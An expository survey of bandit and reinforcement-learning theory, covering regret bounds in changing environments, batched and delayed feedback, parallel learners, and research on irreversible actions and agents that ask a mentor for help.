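Besbes and his co-authors match their lower bound, up to a factor that grows with ln K, by restarting Exp3 at regular intervals. Exp3's guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, so it covers drift between restarts. But it compares the agent with the best single arm, and the switching oracle can do better. If the averages move by a total of $v$ during an interval of $n$ rounds, the oracle beats the best single arm by at most $2vn$. Over all the intervals, this adds at most $2Vn$ to the regret. Shorter intervals reduce this term but make the agent relearn more often. The interval length that best balances the two effects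 gives the rate $T^{2/3}$.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, though. In the example, Exp3 restarts about every 11,000 patients under the paper's formula, and this argument gives an upper bound of about 38,000 lost cures, while the lower bound is 1,250. In simulations with two arms, V = 3 and up to 40,000 rounds, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3.

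### Exploration as a running cost

If the environment keeps changing at the same rate, V is proportional to T, and so is the lower bound. A longer horizon therefore does not reduce the average loss per round, because the agent's knowledge goes out of date as fast as the agent acquires it.

In the block example, the doctor loses at least 1.25 cures per 1,000 patients for as long as she practises. Now suppose one treatment is better by five percentage points, and which one is better may change every 50 patients. The variation per patient is then 1,000 times as high, but the minimum loss is only ten times as high, at 12.5 cures per 1,000 patients, because the bound grows with the cube root of the variation.

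Garivier and Moulines show that using a sliding window limits the regret from abrupt switches. If the environment switches in at most a fraction $r$ of rounds, and the gaps do not shrink, regret is at most of order $T\sqrt{r\ln(1/r)}$. Rarer switches lower the bound on regret per round, but for a fixed $r$ the bound on total regret is still linear in $T$.

### Algorithms that detect change

To choose a restart interval or a window, an agent needs to know roughly how much the environment will change. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) removed this requirement for abrupt switches. Its algorithm, AdSwitch, achieves a nearly optimal worst-case regret rate without knowing the number of switches.

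*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) extended this to many kinds of environment with a method called MASTER. It takes an algorithm designed for fixed environments, schedules copies of it to run for different durations, and at each step follows the shortest copy scheduled for that step. Short runs detect large changes quickly, while long runs collect enough data to detect small ones. The underlying algorithm must supply an optimistic forecast of its reward. In a fixed environment, this forecast should be at least as high as the best achievable reward, and the average gap between the forecast and the rewards received should shrink over time. A clear violation of either property is evidence that the environment has changed, so MASTER restarts.

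Leaving out factors other than L, V and T, and logarithms, its regret is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\ V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\}$$

The agent doesn't need to know L or V, and no algorithm could improve on this rate even if it knew both. In MDPs without resets, however, MASTER needs to know either the largest diameter or the amount of change. If it knows neither, Wei and Luo's guarantee has an extra term of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 at a million steps.

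Even these algorithms can't avoid the trade-off between fixed and changing environments. If an agent guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T$ when there are two switches, then by the product bound its regret must be at least of order $\sqrt T$ when there are none. An agent that can't rule out change therefore can't achieve logarithmic regret, even if the environment never changes.

An agent can explore less by ignoring changes that don't matter. If A falls from 50% to 40% while B stays at 60%, the doctor should still give B. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, achieve the rate $\sqrt{LKT}$, up to logarithms, where L counts only the times the best arm changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, also leave out switches that add little total regret if ignored, such as A overtaking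 B by a hundredth of a percentage point for a short time. Neither method requires knowing the number of changes in advance.

### MDPs, prices and doses

In an MDP, both rewards and transitions can change, and *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each its own variation budget. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, proved what they call the first lower bounds for changing MDPs. Without resets, the bound is of order

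$$(SAV)^{1/3}D^{2/3}T^{2/3}$$

The lower bound is the bandit bound with $SA$ arms, multiplied by $D^{2/3}$, where $D$ is the diameter. This extra factor, about 22 for a diameter of 100, arises because a small change in where actions lead can affect many later rewards. With episodes, the episode length $H$ replaces $D$, and an algorithm that periodically discards its estimates comes within a factor of $H^{1/3}$ of the lower bound, ignoring logarithms. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) finds the same dependence on $V$ and $T$ for linear MDPs.

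Changing environments can also require more computation. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (2023) shows that, under standard complexity assumptions, updating an agent's value estimates after one small change can take time roughly proportional to the number of states. A change to one action can raise the value of the next state, which can alter the best action in almost every other state. Unlike the regret bounds, this lower bound holds even if the agent is told exactly what changed.

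Recent work applies the block argument to arms that share a structure. In a *linear bandit*, each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so an agent can learn about one arm from another. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) gives each block new weights and limits their total movement to $P$. With at least as many arms as features, one of its constructions gives a bound of order $(dP)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The number of features replaces the number of arms, which lowers the regret from tracking change but leaves the exponent of $T$ the same.

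*On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets prices for customers with $d$ known characteristics while demand changes. Its lower bound is the first in that field to depend on both the number of characteristics and the amount of change, and it reduces to order $\sqrt{dT}$ when demand is fixed. For choices on a continuous scale, such as drug doses, *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) proves a bound of order $d\sqrt{LT}$ when losses curve upwards around the best dose. Existing kinds of guarantee for slow drift are harder to match, and the paper leaves open whether its algorithm has the best rate when change is measured by how far the best dose moves.

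### Information that soon expires

Sometimes the environment changes too fast for an agent to learn anything useful. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides in each round which of two arms is better by σ. However much a policy explores, it can't pick the better arm more than half the time on average, so every policy has a dynamic regret of $\tfrac12\sigma T$. The same lower bound appears in *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (2009).

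Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, argue that an agent deciding whether to explore should consider how long the information it gains will remain useful. In their example, a player wins a dollar for each head and can toss one of two coins. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but before each toss there is a 99% chance that a new coin of this kind replaces it. One toss reveals everything about the second coin, but that coin will probably be replaced before the next toss. The best strategy is to always toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents a round on average. Thompson sampling tosses the second coin almost half the time and earns at most 75 cents a round on average.

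The alternative, *predictive sampling*, draws a plausible sequence of future rewards, calculates each arm's average reward now if that future were true, and pulls the arm with the highest value. Knowing the second coin's future rewards gives almost no information about its current one, so its value stays near 50 cents and the agent doesn't pull it. In the paper's simulations, predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling in every changing environment tested.

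The more reward an agent gives up to get information, the longer that information must stay useful. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) consider two arms. The first gives an average reward of 0.8. The second gives the same reward every time, either 0 or 1, until a new draw sets it to 0 or 1 again, which happens with probability $q$ per round. When both values are equally likely, testing the second arm once gives up 0.3 in expected reward. If the arm gives 1, the agent can keep pulling it until it gives 0. With many rounds left, the expected net gain from a test is $0.2/q-0.8$. This is 19.2 if draws happen once every 100 rounds on average, and negative if they happen more often than once every four.

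When $q$ is close to 1, the best agent always pulls the first arm and earns 0.8 per round. The switching oracle earns 0.9, because it pulls the second arm whenever that arm will give a reward of 1. Even the best agent therefore has a dynamic regret of nearly $0.1T$. At $q=1$, the second arm is indistinguishable from a fixed arm that gives a reward of 1 half the time. If we describe it as a fixed arm, the same agent has zero regret, although its actions and rewards are unchanged.

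Comparing the agent with the best single arm creates the opposite problem. If $q$ is close to 0, an agent that follows the second arm's rare changes earns almost 0.9 per round, while the best single arm earns 0.8 in the long run. The agent's regret is then negative, and a worse agent may also appear to do well.

Dynamic regret still ranks two agents correctly in the same environment, since it compares both with the same oracle. But its size doesn't show how much an agent could improve. In the block example with two treatments, a doctor who chooses at random loses 2,500 cures in a million patients, and no policy can lose fewer than about 1,250, so at least half of her loss is unavoidable.

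## Exploring in batches, in parallel and with delayed results

The agents described so far see the result of each trial before they start the next. A doctor who worked this way and had to wait six months to learn whether each patient was cured would need 500,000 years to treat a million patients. In practice, doctors treat many patients at once. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) points out that all clinical trials run in batches. A new drug may go through a pilot, a full trial, and then release to everyone who could benefit. Thousands of patients may take part in the full trial, but their results inform only one decision, which is how to treat the patients in the release.

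A hospital with more beds can treat more patients at once, but it can't make a six-month result arrive sooner. The number of trials and the number of rounds of feedback are therefore separate resources. In this section, T is the number of trials, such as patients treated, and M is the number of batches. A *batch* is a set of trials that the agent chooses in advance and whose results it sees only when all of them are finished.

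### A few growing batches

The doctor's earlier trial, in which she tests both treatments equally and then commits to one, has two batches. If the first batch has $t_1$ patients and one treatment is far better, she loses up to the order of $t_1$ cures. If the gap is only about $1/\sqrt{t_1}$, she can barely detect it from the first batch, and if she chooses the wrong treatment for everyone else, she loses about $T/\sqrt{t_1}$ cures. The two losses are equal when $t_1=T^{2/3}$. For a million patients, this means a first batch of 10,000 patients and a loss of about 10,000 cures in either case.

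With more batches, the same problem arises each time results come in. If the batches end after $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{M-1}$ and $T$ patients, the worst-case regret R is at least of the order of each of these amounts:

$$t_1,\quad \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1}},\quad \frac{t_3}{\sqrt{t_2}},\quad\dots,\quad \frac{T}{\sqrt{t_{M-1}}}$$

So $t_1$ can be at most about $R$, $t_2$ at most about $R^{3/2}$, $t_3$ at most about $R^{7/4}$, and so on up to $T$. Solving for R gives

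$$R\;\gtrsim\;T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

Perchet and colleagues proved this bound for two arms and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithms. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended both results to K arms, which multiplies the bound by $\sqrt K$. The table leaves out K, constants and logarithms.

| Batches | Order of the regret | At T = 1,000,000 | Patients treated by the end of each earlier batch |
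|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T$ | 1,000,000 | none |
| 2 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | $T^{4/7}$ | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 5 | $T^{16/31}$ | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 |
| One per patient | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | |

The three-batch design works because it detects large gaps early and small ones late. A gap of ten percentage points usually shows in the first batch, after a loss of about 135 cures. A gap of one point usually shows by the end of the second, after a loss of about 700. A gap of a tenth of a point may never show, but even giving everyone the worse treatment would then lose only 1,000 cures.

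Using M batches instead of adapting fully multiplies the regret by $T^{1/(2(2^M-1))}$. Each further batch roughly halves the exponent, so about $\log_2\log_2T$ batches bring the factor close to 1. For a million patients, $\log_2\log_2T$ is 4.3, and five batches give a factor of 1.25. Squaring the number of patients to a trillion adds one batch.

The batches have to grow, though. With five equal batches, the first would contain 200,000 patients. If the cure rates differed by ten points, that batch would lose 10,000 cures, although a few thousand patients would have been enough to find the better treatment.

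Perchet and colleagues calculated how long batching would take in a study that measured sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. With batch sizes chosen as above, the study would take a year and a half. UCB2, a variant of the UCB rule that also works in batches, could need as many as 56 batches, which would take 28 years. UCB2 generally had lower regret in simulations, but with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, five batches of increasing size had lower regret than UCB2 with about 50 batches.

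### Why logarithmic regret needs more batches

If one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other only 10%, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 13 cures over a million patients. The three-batch design gives the worse treatment to 1,350 patients before any results arrive, which loses 675 cures, about 50 times as many as this problem requires. The design's worst-case guarantee is unaffected, because it loses more than 675 cures at some other gaps between the cure rates.

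To keep regret close to the necessary minimum at every gap, the doctor must stop experimenting soon after she has enough evidence. If she reaches that point just after one batch ends, she has to continue to the end of the next. She may then experiment on up to $r$ times as many patients as she needed, where $r$ is the total number of patients at the end of the later batch divided by the total at the end of the earlier one. The best design keeps this ratio constant at $T^{1/M}$ for $T$ patients and $M$ batches. For a million patients, the ratio is 100 with three batches, about 16 with five, and about 2 with twenty.

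No design can do better at every gap. Perchet et al. and Gao et al. prove that for any M batches fixed in advance, the regret at some gap Δ is at least of order $KT^{1/M}/\Delta$. Logarithmic regret, up to further logarithmic factors, therefore requires at least on the order of $\ln T/\ln\ln T$ batches, and on the order of $\ln T$ are enough. For a million patients, these are about 5 and 14 batches, ignoring constants.

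### Choosing batch sizes along the way

Gao and colleagues show that choosing the size of each batch after seeing the results of the last hardly helps a doctor save batches. Their lower bounds for such policies are smaller than those for sizes fixed in advance by at most a factor of $M^2$, which is only logarithmic in T for the numbers of batches that matter. The right size depends on the gap, and detecting a small gap from early results is at least as hard as telling which treatment is ahead. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for arms on a continuous scale, such as doses, whose average rewards vary smoothly.

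Prior knowledge about the difficulty of the problem can matter more when there are few batches. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies a setting where the best arm depends on a continuous characteristic, such as a patient's age. The *margin* describes how often the best arm is only slightly better than the others. Not knowing the margin multiplies the regret of every policy with M batches by some power of T, even if the policy chooses its batch sizes as it goes.

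An agent with limited memory also needs more batches. According to *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026), an agent with W bits of memory needs at least on the order of $K/W$ batches to reach the usual $\sqrt{KT}$ rate, up to logarithms. With 10,000 arms and 100 bits, that is about 100 batches, ignoring constants. Without the memory limit, an agent needs about five batches for a million trials.

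### Results that arrive late

Results often arrive one at a time, but late. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how to adapt any ordinary bandit algorithm to this case when each arm's average reward is fixed. The doctor keeps a queue of unused results for each treatment. When the algorithm picks treatment A, she gives the algorithm the next result from A's queue. If the queue is empty, she gives A to every new patient until a result for A comes in.

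The algorithm receives the same kind of data as it would without delay, so on average it requests A no more often. The number of extra patients on A is at most the largest number of results for A missing at any one time. If this number is 100 and the gap is 0.1, the delay adds at most 10 lost cures, however many patients are treated.

Delay adds more regret when an adversary sets the rewards. Suppose results take $d$ rounds to arrive, and the adversary tosses a coin at the start of each block of $d$ rounds to decide which of two arms gives rewards in that block. By the time a result arrives, it is out of date. The agent in effect makes $T/d$ blind guesses, each affecting $d$ rewards. By chance, one arm will finish ahead by about $\sqrt{T/d}$ blocks, or $\sqrt{dT}$ in reward, so the regret compared with the arm that turns out best is of order $\sqrt{dT}$.

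Joulani and colleagues gave an upper bound of order $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$ for this case, which comes from running $d+1$ copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it acts again. They had no lower bound for bandits to show that regret must grow this much. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, then showed that it need not. A single copy of Exp3 that updates whenever a result arrives has regret of order

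$$\sqrt{(d+K)T}$$

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on this rate. With ten arms, a million rounds and a delay of 100, the formula for separate copies gives about 32,000 and the one for a single copy about 10,500. Without delay, the rate is about 3,200.

If delays vary, their sum $D$ replaces $dT$. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives $\sqrt{KT}+\sqrt D$ as the best rate against an adversary. It also reports that when each arm's average is fixed, the added regret depends on the number of missing results and does not grow with the horizon. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends the lower bound against an adversary to agents that see a description of each case before they act.

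An adversary also removes the advantage of using a few growing batches. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026), the adversary sets both the rewards and the batch lengths $b_1,\dots,b_M$, and regret is of order

$$\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+\dots+b_M^2}$$

apart from factors that depend on the number of arms. The matching lower bound for bandits needs a mild assumption about the longest batch. With a million batches of one trial each, the formula gives the familiar 1,000. A thousand equal batches give about 32,000. The three batches that do well with fixed cure rates give about 870,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

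### Many learners at once

If k copies of an agent pool every result immediately, they act like one agent that runs k trials at a time and sees the results after each batch. The extra regret is therefore small if each option's average payoff stays fixed. For example, a thousand doctors who each treat one patient per round, and share all results before the next round, can treat a million patients in 1,000 rounds. If the treatments' cure rates differ by ten percentage points, the doctors lose at most about 100 more cures than a single doctor who sees each result before treating the next patient.

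Without sharing, each doctor has to find the better treatment on her own. If each ran the earlier trial with 100 patients per treatment and then treated her other 800 patients, each would lose about 16 cures, and together they would lose about 16,000.

Against an adversary, sharing observations reduces regret only up to a point. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study N agents in a network where a message takes one round to pass between neighbours. If all the agents are neighbours, the average regret per agent is of order $\sqrt{(1+K/N)T}$, up to logarithms. Once N reaches K, the number of arms, the agents can together see nearly every arm's reward in every round. Adding more agents then hardly reduces the average, because no number of observations reveals what the adversary will do next.

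Communication between learners may itself be slow or resource-intensive. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) study how much faster $k$ learners can find the best arm than one learner, ignoring losses during the search. If the learners communicate only once, at the end, the search is in general at most about $\sqrt k$ times as fast, up to logarithmic factors.

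One hard case has n arms, of which all but two always give zero. For n = 10,000, the two useful arms succeed 51% and 49% of the time. A single learner needs on the order of 10,000 pulls to find them and another 10,000 to tell which is better. If 100 learners have 1,000 pulls each, each can try a tenth of the arms, so about ten learners find the best one. Together they can pull it about 10,000 times, which is just enough. With 500 pulls each, only about five learners would find it, and together they could pull it about 2,500 times, a quarter as many.

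If the learners can communicate during the search, they can divide the arms among themselves, find the two useful ones after about 100 pulls each, and then all work on the comparison. This makes the search about 100 times as fast, ignoring constants.

Hillel and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding an arm within ε of the best. After each round of communication, the learners discard arms that are clearly worse and test the rest more precisely. On the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds are enough for a speed-up of order k. For ε = 0.01, at most eight rounds are needed. If the learners can use only R rounds, the speed-up is about $\varepsilon^{2/R}k$. With the same ε, 100 learners and four rounds, the speed-up is only about 10, no better than that of the method with a single round at the end.

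### When one discovery has to come before the next

In a bandit problem, the agent can try every arm in its first batch, but in an MDP it may not know how to reach a state until it has seen the results of earlier trials. Suppose the earlier combination lock, which clicks after each correct digit, has a 60-digit code. With ten tries per batch, the agent can test every possible next digit and be sure of finding one digit per batch. With 1,000 tries, it can test every combination of the next three digits.

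| Tries per batch | Digits found per batch | Batches needed | Total tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 7 | 6 billion |

More tries per batch reduce the number of batches needed, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Going from a million to a billion tries per batch reduces the number of batches by three and multiplies the total number of tries by 600.

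Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, turn a chain of such locks into a general lower bound. For regret to grow only as $\sqrt N$ over N episodes of H steps, with a factor polynomial in the size of the environment, an agent needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\log_AN}+\log_2\log_2N$$

batches, where A is the number of actions. The second term is the one for bandits. The first arises because a batch of N episodes can search all action sequences only about $\log_AN$ steps beyond what the agent already knows. Their algorithm needs on the order of $H+\log_2\log_2N$ batches and has nearly the best possible regret.

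In that setting, every episode starts in the same state. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) lets the environment choose a different starting state for each batch. If the agent fixes B batches in advance, its regret over T steps is at least of order $dHT/B$, where d is the number of features. The environment can introduce unfamiliar starting states in the longest batches, and the agent repeats its mistake until the batch ends. The agent therefore needs on the order of $\sqrt T$ batches to keep regret at order $\sqrt T$.

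A related measure is the number of *deployments*, or times an agent puts a new policy into use. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies settings where each new policy needs slow safety checks or work on hardware, but collecting data with a policy already in use is easy. The question is how many deployments an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy in a linear MDP if each deployment can supply a large but polynomial number of episodes N.

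The number of deployments needed depends on whether the agent can randomise. If each deployment must use a deterministic policy, the agent needs at least on the order of $dH$ deployments, because each explores only about one of the environment's $dH$ independent directions. If the agent can mix policies, for example by assigning users at random to different ones, the lower bound falls to order $H/\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil$. With ten features, 60 steps and a million episodes per deployment, the two bounds are about 600 and 8, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues give algorithms that match both bounds, the second only up to logarithms, but the algorithm that mixes policies needs more episodes per deployment when some directions are hard to reach.

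The dependence on H disappears if N can be exponentially large, since the agent can then try everything in a single deployment. With N polynomial, no constant number of deployments is enough in general. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the number of batches must also grow with the dimension d, at least as fast as $\ln\ln d$. This growth is extremely slow, but it means that no fixed number of batches is enough for every dimension.

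Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, so the doctor gets too little data to improve the second. Enrolling more patients helps little until she has found a first stage that keeps them in treatment. She wouldn't have to find one first if enough patients came to her already at the second stage. Similarly, an agent may need fewer deployments if its episodes start in states throughout the environment, or if it can reach every state within a few steps.

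## Actions that cannot be undone

A doctor who gives one batch of patients the worse treatment cures fewer of them, but she can still give the next batch the better one. Every regret bound so far assumes that mistakes are recoverable in this way. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) shows where the bounds make this assumption. In bandit problems, bounded rewards limit what one pull can lose. In MDPs, either the environment resets after each episode, or the diameter is finite, so the agent can reach every state from every other. Either condition keeps the agent out of a *trap*, a state from which it can never return to good outcomes. Measuring regret only from the states the agent visits hides the loss from a trap, since an oracle in the same trap would do no better.

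When these assumptions fail, the usual algorithms become dangerous. An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 is likely to try a poorly known action eventually, even if that action leads to a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that it is well known that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps fall into traps in environments that have them.

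### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a doctor treats one chronically ill patient every week for 1,000 weeks. She has two untested drugs, one that will make him healthy for good and one that will kill him, and no information about which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Two possible worlds differ only in which drug is the cure. The doctor has no evidence before her first choice, so she picks the first drug with the same probability $p$ in both. If a wrong choice loses the 999 weeks that follow, her regret is $999(1-p)$ in one world and $999p$ in the other. The average is about 500 whatever $p$ is, so in at least one world she loses about 500 healthy weeks or more. Over $T$ weeks the loss is about $T/2$, so the average loss per week does not shrink as $T$ grows. In the bandit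 problem with two treatments, a similar argument gave a lower bound of only 88 lost cures in a million patients. Here the doctor learns which drug is the cure from a single dose, but if she chose wrongly, she can no longer use that information.

A safe alternative doesn't prevent large regret. If a third drug keeps the patient healthy every other week, she can give it forever without killing him, but her regret is still about 500 because the oracle knows the cure. She needs information from outside her own trials to guarantee anything better.

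### An agent that must try everything

We could ask less of the agent, and require only that it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined this goal. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ be the expected future reward of policy π in environment ν after the history $h_t$ up to step $t$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ be the value of the best policy from the same point. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if in every environment of a given class

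$$V^*_\nu(h_t)-V^\pi_\nu(h_t)\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard. Cohen and his co-authors prove from three premises that even a standard this weak is dangerous.

1. The agent can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. This class includes environments with traps and environments whose rules change over time, and nothing ever resets.
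2. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment of this class.
3. In the true environment, no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever. This is the *No Heaven* assumption. Formally, the value of the agent's future never approaches 1, though single rewards may be maximal again and again.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

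Suppose an experiment destroys the agent one time in a thousand, and the agent has survived it 99 times and gained nothing. Another environment could have been identical so far but bring maximal rewards forever after the 100th run. A program can simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class, and it fits all the agent's data. If the agent never ran the experiment again, its value there would stay below the optimal value of 1, by the No Heaven assumption, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to run the experiment a 100th time, and by the same argument a 101st, without end. Its chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 runs and 0.005% after 10,000, and tends to zero.

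The only other possibility is that the experiment, and every other route to destruction, becomes inaccessible. Cohen and his co-authors call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its normal ability. They concede that an event might also become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that don't involve incapacitation. By their definition, an agent also escapes destruction if it makes its world ever safer, so that every plan's chance of destroying it falls toward zero.

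Some agents meet the second premise. Lattimore and Hutter had proved strong asymptotic optimality impossible, but only for deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomized agent, Inq, that achieves strong asymptotic optimality if it doesn't become more and more farsighted. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more, and its probability of exploring falls to zero.

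The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ never stops exploring, but it explores only about 14 times in the first million steps. If each exploration carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction, the agent would have about a 98.6% chance of surviving those million steps.

### How much the agent already knows

In a post about the result, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, Cohen summed up his attitude as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommended leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted entity.

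One reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that have to do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can get optimal results without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true environment and that one could follow it, but replied that people are only fairly sure about physics. He said more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us either to give up knowledge, and possibly good policies with it, or to destroy ourselves. He gave the example of slowing down science in certain areas in case a discovery proves ruinous, which would be the safe option.

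The theorem does apply less to real agents given this objection. The proof depends on a world in which the 100th run of a fruitless experiment leads to paradise, and an agent that dismisses such worlds can stop after 99 runs, or before the first. The theorem is therefore a reason not to demand optimality in every computable environment. Cohen and his co-authors similarly call it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring once the risk seems too high.

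Cohen's reply applies to more ordinary ignorance. A doctor may be certain of all known physics and still not know which of two new drugs is deadly, and the Heaven or Hell problem requires only that either drug could be the deadly one.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and his co-authors put the advice about trusted entities into practice with an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes lets a mentor choose its action, more often when the expected information gain is higher. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible steps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it is an idealised design that assigns probabilities to every computable environment,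 and it needs a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster it is meant to avoid.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how much help an agent needs. In round $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as a description of a patient, and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

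$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. A product is much less forgiving than a sum. Suppose an agent takes a 1% risk on 1,000 rounds out of a million and no risk on the others. Its average risk per round is only one in 100,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 0.004%. Ordinary regret bounds make the average loss small, while here the total has to go to zero as the horizon grows.

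The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns from the mentor's actions and from an assumption called *local generalization*, which limits how risky it is to copy what the mentor did in a similar case:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

### When a few questions are not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks questions in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that its worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value.

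Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each decides which of two actions is safe there. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe one time in 20,000. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Asking about one section therefore gives the agent no information about its neighbours.

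The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It is wrong about half the time in those sections, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000, while the mentor is never at risk. At longer horizons, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, and the agent's chance of survival then tends to zero.

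The example is hard because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. If the agent knows that the mentor gives one treatment below some age and the other above it, it learns about many other ages from each answer. One measure of the complexity of a class of policies is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. The VC dimension of the age rules is 1, because they cannot produce all four combinations of treatments for two patients of different ages. In the construction with sections, it equals the number of sections.

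Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that regret and the rate of questions can both go to zero if the agent knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's policy. The inputs must also be spread out enough that no group of them is more than a fixed factor likelier than under a uniform distribution. If an adversary may choose the inputs freely, their result instead requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that is infinite for the age rule when age can take any value.

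The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her. It also asks whenever it has no sufficiently similar precedent for the action it is about to take. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit the risk of each one. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most about one in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. It asks on the order of 100,000 questions.

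The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it means little if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. It also does not ensure that the agent achieves anything besides staying safe.

### High reward without resets

The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues adds reward. The agent acts in an MDP that never resets, may contain traps and may have infinitely many states. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the agent's total reward. An agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven therefore has a regret of $T-1$.

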